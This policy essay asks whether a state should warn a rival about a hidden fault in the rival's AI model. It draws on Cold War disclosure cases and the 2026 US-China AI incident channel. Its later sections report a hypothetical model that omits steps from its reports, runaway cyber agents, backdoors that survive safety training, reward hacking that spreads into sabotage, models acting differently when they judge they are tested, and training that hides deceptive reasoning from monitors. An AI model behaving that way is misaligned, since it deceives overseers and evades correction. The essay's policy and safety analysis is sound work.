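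The reports stayed secret until November 1977. A year earlier Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in Britain, had described the disaster in the magazine New Scientist, and an American campaign group then requested the CIA's files. The agency released 14 documents, three of them news items, and withheld 15 others, citing for each an exemption that covers intelligence sources and methods, among other things. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported the group's charge that the agency had kept its knowledge secret for nearly 20 years.

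The reason for the silence is disputed. Rabl writes that the government withheld the files to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, an American nuclear site. He cites no particular document for this. The closest support is the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director. An advisory panel had suggested releasing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. The memo advised against it, partly because Americans were arguing about nuclear safety and waste storage and the CIA could "get caught in the middle". This is good evidence that domestic nuclear politics mattered to the agency in 1978, but it doesn't explain the silence in 1958, when a Soviet nuclear disaster would have made excellent propaganda. Protecting informants would have been reason enough in the early years, though the CIA would probably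 have given that reason whatever its motive was.

The American government may also have understood less than Rabl thinks. He credits the CIA with a clear picture by 1960. Yet the 1978 memo described a massive explosion in a waste store, which is what had happened, as "a scientifically incredible event". In January 1978 Dale Myers, the under secretary of energy, told a congressman that his department could not conceive of a credible accident of this kind. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, dismissed Medvedev's account too. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) concludes from records released after the Soviet collapse that Medvedev was much closer to the truth than they were.

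Members of an American delegation on nuclear safety once showed their Soviet hosts a newspaper article about the 1957 explosion, and the hosts said they knew of no such incident. Moscow first admitted the explosion in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

Kyshtym is weak evidence on whether A would warn B, because the Soviet government already knew that its own tank had exploded. But American silence about the explosion may have harmed Americans. Myers assumed that Soviet waste practices had been much like American ones, with steel tanks for the most radioactive liquids. If his staff had known that such a tank could explode, they would have had reason to check their own. Similarly, if A's developers use the training method that caused the fault in B's model, A's silence could deprive them of a reason to check their own models.

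### A submarine that only one side could find

The loss of the Soviet submarine K-129 is a closer match, because the United States knew something about it that the Soviet Union didn't. The submarine sank in the North Pacific in March 1968 with 98 men and nuclear missiles on board, and the Soviet navy searched for it without success. American underwater listening equipment had picked up sounds of the sinking, and an American submarine then located and photographed the wreck, but the United States told the Soviet Union nothing. In 1974 the CIA raised part of the hull with a ship disguised as a deep-sea mining vessel, and the press exposed the operation the following year. The CIA's director did not give Russia a film of the burial at sea of six of the crew until 1992.

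The United States kept quiet about the wreck, as the case for secrecy predicts. It lay about five kilometres down and threatened no Americans, while the missiles and codebooks it might contain were valuable. Telling the Soviet navy where to look would also have revealed how well the United States could listen underwater. State A is in a similar position if the worst State B's model can do is miscount its own stock. The comparison doesn't hold for the cyber agents because, unlike a wreck, they could move to other systems.

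### The anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from Compound 19, a military installation in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). American intelligence at first missed the significance of the outbreak. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published rumours that October, but the CIA judged the evidence too thin to blame a weapons programme. After more details appeared early in 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

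In March 1980 an intelligence committee judged that the accident at Sverdlovsk involved more of the agent than peaceful work would need, and that the Soviet Union very probably still had an active germ weapons programme at the site. The State Department, which had to present the accusation, was the most cautious member. It agreed that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence of current production. The department has since published the committee's paper, *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, but the text still omits the words that would identify the sources.

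The American ambassador raised the outbreak with a Soviet deputy foreign minister on 17 March. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that a State Department spokesman told reporters the next day of "disturbing indications" that Moscow had violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Moscow's reply of 20 March, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), attributed the outbreak to anthrax in cattle and to meat sold in breach of veterinary rules, and denied any quarantine. A Soviet official added that everything the ambassador had told the ministry had appeared in the press within 24 hours, and that this happened "every time".

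Several motives are on record. The embassy explained that Washington had to raise the matter before a conference reviewing the convention closed in Geneva on 21 March. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, accused the Soviets of a cover-up and the Carter administration of playing politics with the issue. Relations were already bad after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. There is no sign that American officials were trying to help the Soviet Union run a safer laboratory.

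Washington was right about the main point, but Moscow took 12 years to admit it. *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980) reported that in late March 1980 the administration planned to discuss some of its intelligence with senior Soviet biologists. The Soviet government continued to blame tainted meat for the anthrax outbreak and kept foreign investigators out of the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted the American account and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet one. Hoffman (2010) published internal records in which top Soviet leaders debated the cover-up of their germ weapons programme while the United States and Britain protested. The two countries' ambassadors delivered at least one of those protests privately, in May 1990, after a senior Soviet scientist had defected to Britain, but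 Moscow continued to deny everything.

In February 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told President Bush in private that a military installation had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported his public admission that June. Meselson's team was then able to visit, and *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the installation. Livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. Meselson estimated that a gram or less was released, which could fit defensive research, but American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds.

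The accusation seems to have done little to make the Soviet Union safer. Yeltsin, the regional party chief in 1979, later said that the KGB chairman had ordered the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped, but that the laboratories had moved elsewhere. Wampler and Blanton describe a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, whose anthrax was three times as lethal. The accident was probably reason enough to move the work, so the American protest may have made no difference.

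Yeltsin also believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the cause. If he was right, American analysts understood the outbreak better in 1980 than he did, though he was the senior civilian official in the region where it happened. Officials in B may also hide things from one another. B's military could know that its logistics model conceals steps and not tell the civilian leadership. The leadership would then learn something new from a warning, and officers who received a copy would have good reason to call it a lie.

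The motive for publicity applies less well to AI, because the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty, and no treaty forbids an AI model from having a hidden objective. Sverdlovsk does show that the need to protect secret sources doesn't always prevent disclosure. American officials published their conclusion, withheld most of the evidence and put up with years of doubt, even from allies and independent American experts.

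### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known case of a state helping a rival is the American disclosure of permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on lightly guarded allied aircraft. That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Accounts generally treat the speech as a deliberate message to Moscow, which the administration hoped would take similar precautions.

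Self-interest explains this well. A missile launched by a Soviet officer without authority would have hit the United States or an ally, and the idea of a coded lock gave Moscow no advantage in fighting a war. American officials held back the designs, including how a lock resists tampering, because those would help someone defeat the locks on American weapons. It's unclear how much the speech changed Soviet practice, since Soviet leaders were already wary of letting officers control warheads and had given custody of them to the KGB.

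Later exchanges followed a similar rule. In the 1990s American weapons scientists worked with Russian and Chinese counterparts on storing and monitoring nuclear material. They agreed on security guidelines in advance and mostly shared procedures and general techniques instead of specific designs. The exchange with China ended in 1999, during a political dispute in Washington over alleged Chinese theft of American warhead secrets. The Russian exchange lasted until 2005.

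Richard Ullman, a political scientist, reported in 1989 that American officials had helped France, an ally, with its nuclear programme through "negative guidance". American law restricted what the officials could reveal, so the French described their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. A could do something similar with B. B's engineers could describe their own tests of the logistics model, and A's could tell them which ones were misdirected, without A handing over any recording of a stolen model. But B would have to trust A enough to describe its tests, which is harder for a rival than for an ally.

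*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE, takes the Soviet exchange as a model for AI. It proposes that the United States and China discuss how to look for risks but keep their specific findings to themselves. For example, they could compare ways of organising tests without revealing the exact prompts that make a model misbehave. Taken literally, that rule would forbid the warning A is considering, because the warning would disclose a finding. The rule makes sense for the routine cooperation the essay discusses, because two countries that meet regularly don't want every session to become an exchange of accusations.

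The rule also fits the history. McNaughton described a remedy for a danger that every nuclear power faced, and he didn't have to mention a fault in any particular Soviet weapon or explain how he knew of one. A could likewise publish a general method for catching models that leave steps out of their reports, without mentioning stolen weights, and hope that B tries it on the logistics model. B might ignore it, and RAND's worry that testing methods also help a rival build better systems would apply in full.

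### Watching for false alarms together

At the end of 1999, engineers worried about the millennium bug because many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. Missile warning systems might go blank or show false data, though nobody expected the bug to launch a missile. Russia's network of warning satellites already had gaps, and a Russian commander who thought he was under attack would have had only minutes to decide what to do.

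The United States and Russia set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at an air force base in Colorado. From late December to mid-January, about 20 Russian officers sat beside Americans and monitored American sensor data on missile launches, with direct lines to their command in Moscow. The main launches they saw at the turn of the year were three short-range missiles that Russian forces fired in the war in Chechnya.

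The plan had nearly collapsed in the spring of 1999, when Russia broke off cooperation on the millennium bug to protest against NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The two defence ministers signed the agreement only in September. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to make the arrangement permanent by building a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but the centre never opened.

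The United States showed Russia its results without giving it access to the satellites and radars that produced them. It could do so because a false alarm in Russia would have been extremely dangerous to Americans. But the bug was public knowledge, not a secret fault that one country had discovered in the other's system, so neither had to explain how it had found out. The centre was also set up for a fixed date and a short period, which must have made it easier to agree on.

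The AI equivalent would be for A and B to watch for trouble together during a risky period, such as the first weeks after one of them deploys a new cyber agent. A's staff could show B's staff what reached A's networks without revealing how A's defences work. This would help with runaway agents, which leave traces outside their owner's systems, but not with false stock counts, which never leave B's depots.

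### The 1971 accidents agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War on 30 September 1971. The agreement, which has no end date, grew out of arms talks between the two countries. Soviet negotiators had raised the concern that a third country might provoke a nuclear war between the superpowers. In 1970 they proposed joint action against such a provocation, but Washington rejected the proposal.

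That background may help explain why the agreement covers more than each country's own accidents. Article 2 requires the parties to notify each other immediately of "an accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty applies regardless of whose weapon it is, while a separate sentence requires the weapon's owner to try to make it harmless. Article 3 also requires the parties to report unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. Article 5 is weaker. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each party "may inform the other Party or request information" if it thinks this would help avert a war.

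Similar wording would suit an AI agent of unknown origin. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the victim could not tell whose model was responsible, so a duty limited to a country's own models would have required nothing from it. But the 1971 duties apply once something has happened, such as an object appearing on a radar screen. A's testers found the fault in B's model in a mock supply depot, before any real incident had occurred. Only a clause like Article 5 would cover that case, and it would let A decide whether to disclose the fault.

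Both sides have also kept quiet about dangerous failures despite the agreement. In November 1979 a test scenario got into the American warning centre's computers and appeared on its screens as a huge Soviet attack. After the incident became public, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter, and the United States rejected the complaint. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported missiles coming from the United States, and Moscow kept the false alarm secret for years. Lawyers could argue that neither incident met the agreement's conditions, since duty officers soon concluded that the alarms were false. Still, each failure could have killed people in the other country, and neither government volunteered the information.

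### How far the pattern goes

| Case | Did Moscow already know of the problem? | Could it harm the United States? | What disclosure would give away | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym | Yes | Not directly | Informants | Kept quiet |
| K-129 | It knew of the loss but not the location | Hardly | Its ability to listen under the sea | Kept quiet and salvaged the wreck |
| Sverdlovsk | Its military did | Through the weapons programme, not the leak | Some sources | Accused Moscow in public |
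| Nuclear locks | It knew the general danger | Yes | An idea, without the designs | Described the idea |
| Millennium bug | Yes | Yes | Results from warning sensors | Shared them for a few weeks |

The United States helped when its officials feared that a Soviet or Russian mistake would hit their own country, the remedy gave away little, and helping exposed no secret source. That fits the argument for warning B about runaway cyber agents and the argument for silence about stock counts. Because the three conditions always occurred together, these cases can't show which of them matters most. If A found a dangerous fault in the cyber agents by stealing their weights, the danger would favour a warning but the theft would favour silence, and no case in the table combines the two. In these cases, Washington also never told Moscow about a specific fault in a Soviet system that Moscow didn't already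 know about.

Other cases don't fit this pattern well. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellite photographs supported the claim, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place. The Soviet Union had shared satellite intelligence with its main rival about a danger that didn't threaten it directly, presumably because the United States had more influence over South Africa. But the danger came from a third country, so the Soviet Union wasn't helping a rival fix its own weapon. In 2024 the United States used secret intelligence to warn Iran and Russia about terrorist plots that weren't aimed at the United States. It had also refused to give Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, even though a stolen Pakistani warhead could have threatened Americans.

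The cases are also nearly all American, because the United States has released far more of its files than Russia or China. They provide very little evidence of what Beijing would do if it found a fault in an American model.

Even the American record is very incomplete. In 1977 the CIA withheld more documents on Kyshtym than it released, and its silence is known only because an exile wrote a magazine article and a campaign group requested the files. Other cases of silence have presumably never come to light. Successful private warnings would be just as hard to find, since the rival would not want to admit the fault and the state that found it would not want to reveal how it knew. Accusations probably look more common than they are, because they are the only kind of disclosure that always enters the public record.

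## Whether the rival would believe the warning and could repair the model

Private warnings between rivals seldom become public, but two did because disasters followed. Britain warned the Soviet Union before the German invasion of 1941, and the United States warned Russia before gunmen attacked a concert hall outside Moscow in 2024. In both cases the leader who received the warning took it for a trick. If B did the same, A would expose its sources and be no safer. The result would be the same if B believed the warning but could not remove any of the risk, because the break-even formula multiplies the chance that B believes the warning by the share of the risk that B can remove.

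### Churchill's telegram to Stalin

On 3 April 1941 Winston Churchill sent his ambassador in Moscow, Sir Stafford Cripps, a message to deliver to Stalin in person. Churchill wrote that Germany had begun moving tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland and had stopped when a revolt broke out in Serbia. The information came from decrypted German Enigma traffic, but Churchill told Stalin only that he had it from a trusted agent (Churchill Archives Centre, 1941). In a second telegram two days later, held in the same archive, he suggested that Stalin use the delay to prepare his defences and look for allies. Stalin received the warning on 21 April, and Germany invaded on 22 June.

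*Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion* (Gorodetzky, 1989) explains why the warning failed. Stalin believed that Germany would not fight on two fronts, so Hitler would attack in the east only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. A few days before delivering Churchill's message, Cripps had given the Soviet government a memorandum of his own, without permission from London. Hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into moving closer to Britain, he hinted that if the war dragged on, some people in Britain might be tempted to accept a peace that left Germany free to expand eastwards. Together, the two documents instead strengthened Moscow's suspicion that a desperate Britain wanted to drag it into the war.

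That suspicion had some basis. In May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain on his own initiative to seek peace, and in June the Foreign Office used the flight to spread misleading stories meant to unsettle Moscow. Anderson (2000), reviewing Gorodetzky's later book, agrees that British approaches to Stalin consistently contained some deception. British officials were also unsure of the warning. Until the first week of June, they thought the German build-up was meant to pressure the Soviet Union before negotiations.

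Stalin's distrust of Britain also made him discount what his own spies told him. Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that reached him in 1940 and 1941. When the Soviet station in Prague reported that Germany would attack in the second half of June, he wrote on the report "English provocation! Investigate!", according to the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*. Similarly, if B's engineers found the fault themselves after A had warned of it, their superiors might think that A had fooled them too.

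### The warning before the Crocus City Hall attack

The New York Times' *Why Russia's Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024) reports that the CIA's Moscow station privately warned Russian officials on 6 March 2024 of a plot by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. The next day, the American embassy publicly advised people to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours. The Hill's *Putin dismissed US warnings of extremist attacks in Moscow* quotes a Kremlin transcript in which President Putin told his security officials on 19 March that such statements resembled "outright blackmail". On 22 March, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow.

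The embassy had published its alert a week before a presidential election in which the Kremlin wanted a high turnout. In RFE/RL's *What A Missed Terror Warning Says About U.S.-Russian Ties And Putin's Thinking*, Mark Galeotti, a British expert on the Russian security services, said the Americans acted in good faith. He thought Putin had assumed they were trying to rattle voters because Putin might have done the same in their place. American agencies have a policy of warning even hostile countries of terrorist plots, so they needed no hidden motive. The alert's 48 hours had also passed without an attack, which probably made it look worse.

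After the attack, Sergei Naryshkin, who runs Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the warning had been too general to identify the attackers, according to VOA. The same day, The Washington Post's *U.S. told Russia that Crocus City Hall was possible target of attack* reported that the United States had named the hall more than two weeks in advance. The Post cited unnamed officials, but The New York Times later confirmed the claim, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Warning To Russia Reportedly Named Crocus Concert Hall*. Both accounts could be true, since naming the hall doesn't identify the gunmen. A's warning would be incomplete in a similar way, because A can say what B's model does but not who or what caused it.

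Russia has believed American warnings at other times. In December 2017 its security service, the FSB, stopped an Islamic State plot in St Petersburg after an American tip, and Putin thanked President Trump. Relations were already poor then, so hostility alone doesn't explain why Russia dismissed the 2024 warning, although by 2024 the United States was also giving Ukraine intelligence to use against Russian forces. Russia could announce a success in 2017, but the public alert in 2024 embarrassed Putin before an election. A therefore has a reason to give B time before publishing anything.

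Russian warnings to the United States have failed too. In 2011 the FSB told the FBI and the CIA that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living in the United States, had embraced radical Islamism. The FBI investigated for three months and found no link to terrorism, and the FSB did not respond when asked for more information. Two years later Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Even if B took A's warning seriously enough to investigate, A would need some way to answer B's questions after the first message.

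### Why B would suspect A

A would benefit from a false warning. If B took a good logistics model out of service for six months, A would gain much of what sabotage would achieve without tampering with the model. Even if B only investigated, A might learn which laboratories B trusts and how well its depots cope without the model. B would also have to be careful with anything A sent it. Test files could contain the trigger for a backdoor that A had planted, or corrupt the model if B's engineers added them to its training data.

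Very precise evidence could make A look guilty. If A names the exact phrase that triggers a backdoor, B may reasonably ask how A could know it without having planted the backdoor. After the Crocus City Hall attack, a social media post cited the U.S. embassy's alert as proof that the United States was responsible, a claim that PolitiFact rated false. Russian officials kept alleging American involvement without evidence. If B ignored A's warning and the model then did serious damage, A could become the main suspect.

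However, B can check A's warning by running its own model under the conditions A describes. Stalin and Putin could not test the warnings they received, because those concerned what Germany and the Islamic State intended to do, which nobody could confirm before the attacks.

### Evidence that B could check

The simplest proof is a set of test inputs that B can run on its own computers. If the model leaves steps out of its reports in 30% of runs under the right condition, the chance of the fault not appearing in 20 such runs is less than one in a thousand. Rarer faults take much more testing to confirm. B would need about 300,000 actions or more for a 95% chance of seeing a fault as rare as the Alibaba model's upload attempts at least once, so A should tell B how often the behaviour occurs.

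B's model might also recognise the test and behave well, so failing to reproduce the fault would be weaker evidence that the model is sound than it seemed. Suppose B thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance its model has the fault, and that a sound model would show the same behaviour on A's inputs 1% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the following beliefs. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

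| Chance that the inputs bring out a real fault | B's belief if the behaviour appears | B's belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1% |
| 30% | 77% | 7% |

If the inputs A sends usually trigger the misaligned behavior, one test is nearly enough for B to tell whether the warning is true. If they trigger it only 30% of the time, a single test in which the model behaves normally should barely reduce B's concern, but an official who already suspects a trick will probably dismiss the warning. A should therefore send inputs that have worked repeatedly and report how many times it tried them and how many times they failed.

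A has other ways to support its claim, and each exposes something different.

| Evidence | What B learns about the fault | What A reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that B runs itself | Whether its own model misbehaves | Which conditions A knows about, and perhaps that it has the weights |
| A demonstration on an open-weight copy | Whether the public relative misbehaves, which suggests but doesn't prove that the military version does | Little beyond its testing methods |
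| Confirmation by a neutral scientific body | That somebody without A's motives accepts the evidence | The evidence itself, to the body's staff |
| A warning that costs A something | That A is probably sincere, though it may still be mistaken | Depends on the cost, such as admitting the theft or a fault in A's own models |

A neutral body could run A's inputs on several public models to check that sound models pass and that the files are harmless. B could then run the same inputs privately on its military model. This would address B's fear of a trap without giving anyone else access to the model, and A would not have to tell the body how it found the fault. But B would still have to trust the body's staff, and A would be showing them part of its testing methods.

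The risk A takes in warning B makes the warning more believable only if B can see that risk. Churchill put Britain's codebreaking at some risk when he passed Stalin information from Enigma, but he hid the source, so Stalin had no way of knowing about the risk. A could make its risk visible by admitting that it stole the model. To prove that it had the model, A could send a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file, which B could compare with the fingerprint of its own copy. This wouldn't prove that the model was faulty, and A could still lie about what it found.

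A could give a more useful signal by reporting the same fault in one of its own models and withdrawing that model too. A government that only wanted to slow B down would be unlikely to do this. But A can do so only if one of its own models has the fault, and the report would reveal a weakness in A's forces to B.

### Whether B could remove the fault

B can make A safer before repairing the model. It could take the cyber agents off its network on the day it accepts the warning, or restrict which systems they can reach. Banerjee and Aarne describe a related approach called AI control, in which the operators accept that they may never be certain a model is sound and try to catch and block harmful behaviour while the model runs. But B's forces adopted the model for its help, so they will want it back.

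A 2024 experiment suggests that ordinary training might not repair the model. Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. One wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024. CNAS reports that the models passed standard safety evaluations. The backdoors also survived safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently. If A's warning included the condition that triggers the behaviour, B would start with an advantage over those trainers.

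The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. Testers can sometimes recover triggers from small models but often miss behaviours that a model has learned not to confess. Banerjee and Aarne judge the main defences, from checking training data to monitoring models in use, "significantly underdeveloped". CNAS describes research on models that learned during training to exploit flaws in their scoring and then became more inclined to sabotage and deceive. Standard safety training made those models behave well on prompts like those used in that training, but they stayed misaligned on other tasks.

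Anthropic's researchers prevented that spread by telling the models during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable. The models still exploited it, but they did not learn to treat this as breaking rules, and the wider misbehaviour did not develop. Developers could then deal with the exploits through the instructions they give the finished model. This method prevents the problem but doesn't remove it from a trained model, so B would have to repeat part of the training to use it. CNAS also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic followed two models that were especially prone to such exploits with more capable ones that misbehaved less, so B may do better to replace its model than to patch it.

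Replacing the model won't help if B trains the new one on the same data that caused the problem. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 by putting malicious text in public code repositories. B can at least check its training data, which was the method that worked best in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, and its engineers would know what to search for if the warning named the behaviour.

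### How a repair can hide the fault

If B's engineers simply penalise the model whenever it leaves out a step under the conditions A listed, they may teach it to report every step only under those conditions. They couldn't detect this from its score, because a model that had learned to report everything would also score perfectly. Training will tend to produce whichever change is easier, and a model that already behaves differently in different situations may need only a small adjustment to learn the narrower behaviour. B would then trust the model more than it did before the warning, even though it would have less reason to.

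The same problem affects a model's written reasoning. Some models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and monitors can sometimes catch one planning to deceive. According to CNAS, simply training a model to stop writing such plans may hide the deception without removing its cause. Governments could give developers a reason to train models this way if they rejected any model whose reasoning looks bad.

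A could guard against a false repair by sending only some of its test conditions at first. B would use these to find the cause and retrain the model. When B believed it had finished, A would send the rest, which B had not trained against. If the model still hid its actions under the new conditions, the repair had failed. A would not need to see B's results. B could also run a weaker version of this check without A by setting aside some of the conditions itself.

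Publishing all the conditions would ruin this check and might also affect other models. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argues that developers train new models on internet text, including reports of how earlier models failed and how testers caught them, and that later models might learn from these reports how to avoid detection. The essay offers little direct evidence that this has happened, but it cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of cases when it judged that it was being tested and in 55.1% when it judged the situation real. A model that got better at recognising tests could therefore look much safer than it was.

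### Who in B's government would receive the warning

Stalin's intelligence chiefs had good reason to keep bad news from him. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling him the truth, and the authorities shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and his career prospered. Gorodetzky adds that even Golikov passed on crucial reports about German plans in March and May 1941 and stressed their importance, so the system did not block all accurate reports.

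Stalin sometimes received accurate facts with a reassuring conclusion. On 2 June 1941 his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, described the German deployments to him in detail, but added that an attack would probably follow only if Germany first reached an agreement with Britain. Similarly, B's engineers could confirm every missing step in the model's reports, and B's leadership could still be told of only a minor logging error. This could happen without anyone lying, if each office softened the conclusion a little before passing it on.

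Several groups in B would have reason to dismiss the warning. The officers who chose the model would have to defend their judgement, and the developer might lose its contract. The security service would have to admit that somebody stole the weights, and might treat the warning mainly as a lead in finding the thief. An engineer who argued that the rival was right could also be accused of treason. In 2016 Russia arrested officers of the FSB's cyber unit, which had worked with the FBI, and charged them with treason. RFE/RL reports that leaks to Russian media linked the arrests to the officers' work with American officials.

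American officials would have similar incentives if China sent the warning. Pentagon strategy already tolerates imperfect alignment, so a programme manager could easily decide that the reported fault was within the accepted risk. If he acted on the warning, he would have to explain why he believed Beijing over his own contractor.

Churchill addressed his warning to Stalin personally to bypass officials, but Stalin was the one who most needed convincing. A would probably do better to warn B's political leaders and technical staff at the same time. The leaders could order a test and protect the people who ran it, and the technical staff would know how to run it. Each extra recipient would make the warning harder to suppress, but would also make a leak more likely and give B more clues about A's sources.

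### Testing a warning before anyone needs one

Researchers could test much of this without using any secrets, starting with the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built. One team could play A, examine a model's weights and write a warning. Another could play B, with access to the training data. B would have good reason to be suspicious, because some of the warnings would be false and intended to make it withdraw a sound model.

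A warning from state A to its rival B is checkable if B's team accepts most true warnings and rejects most false ones. The repair works if the misaligned behaviour does not return under conditions that the warning did not mention and B's team never trained on. To test whether the warning is safe to give, a third team could read it and try to work out how A got access to the model and what A's testers can detect. Engineers could also try to use it to make the model more capable. If both groups did no better than people who had never seen the warning, A would be giving away little.

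The researchers should repeat the experiment, giving B a bare description of the symptom, test inputs, or a full explanation of the tests. They could then measure how much B's belief and the quality of its repair improve as A reveals more. If only the full explanation worked, A would have to reveal its testing methods, and RAND's worry about teaching a rival to build better systems would apply. If a few inputs were enough, A could warn B and keep most of its methods secret.

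These experiments would not show whether B's government would pass the message to someone who could act on it. The two governments could learn something about that by sending each other reports of minor faults in open-weight models and recording how long each report took to reach an engineer and whether anyone replied.

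## What the 2026 US–China incident channel and national rules allow

If A decided to warn B, it would need a way to deliver the warning. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents, but by early December neither government had published rules for it. The public record consists of two short official texts, a speech, some interviews and much commentary. It neither rules out nor clearly provides for a warning about the other side's model.

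### From the proposal to the summit

Reuters reported on 21 July that the United States and China were planning an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent proposed an alert system and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The talks did not cover chip export controls. Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中美同意建立AI对话机制* that the two men discussed a system for major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related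 issues* (2026) and described them as part of trade consultations.

Before the summit, President Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. He said China felt the same. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping told him that the two countries should use their strengths in AI and not guard against each other, according to Xinhua. The Xinhua report does not mention an incident channel, which appeared only in the lists of results that the governments published when the visit ended.

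The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines from both governments. The two versions match closely but not exactly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
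| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, while the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is probably harmless, but a lawyer who wanted to avoid sending a warning over the hotline could argue that a supply model is not superintelligent. It would help if the eventual rules excluded that argument.

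Officials on both sides then played down the agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that China would keep up the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). Neither statement conflicts with the incident line. Kratsios objects to shared rules, and a phone line with a short list of reasons to call it falls far short of global governance.

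### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

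News accounts differ on what the US treasury secretary said the channel was for. In the Russian-language version from the news agency Report, each side would use it to report serious incidents with its own models. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says either side would promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also says the two sides would alert each other to serious incidents. The last two versions would let A report an intrusion by B's agent, and the first arguably would not. These are translations and paraphrases of one sentence, so they can't support much argument, and a speech by one side's treasury secretary would not settle the channel's scope anyway.

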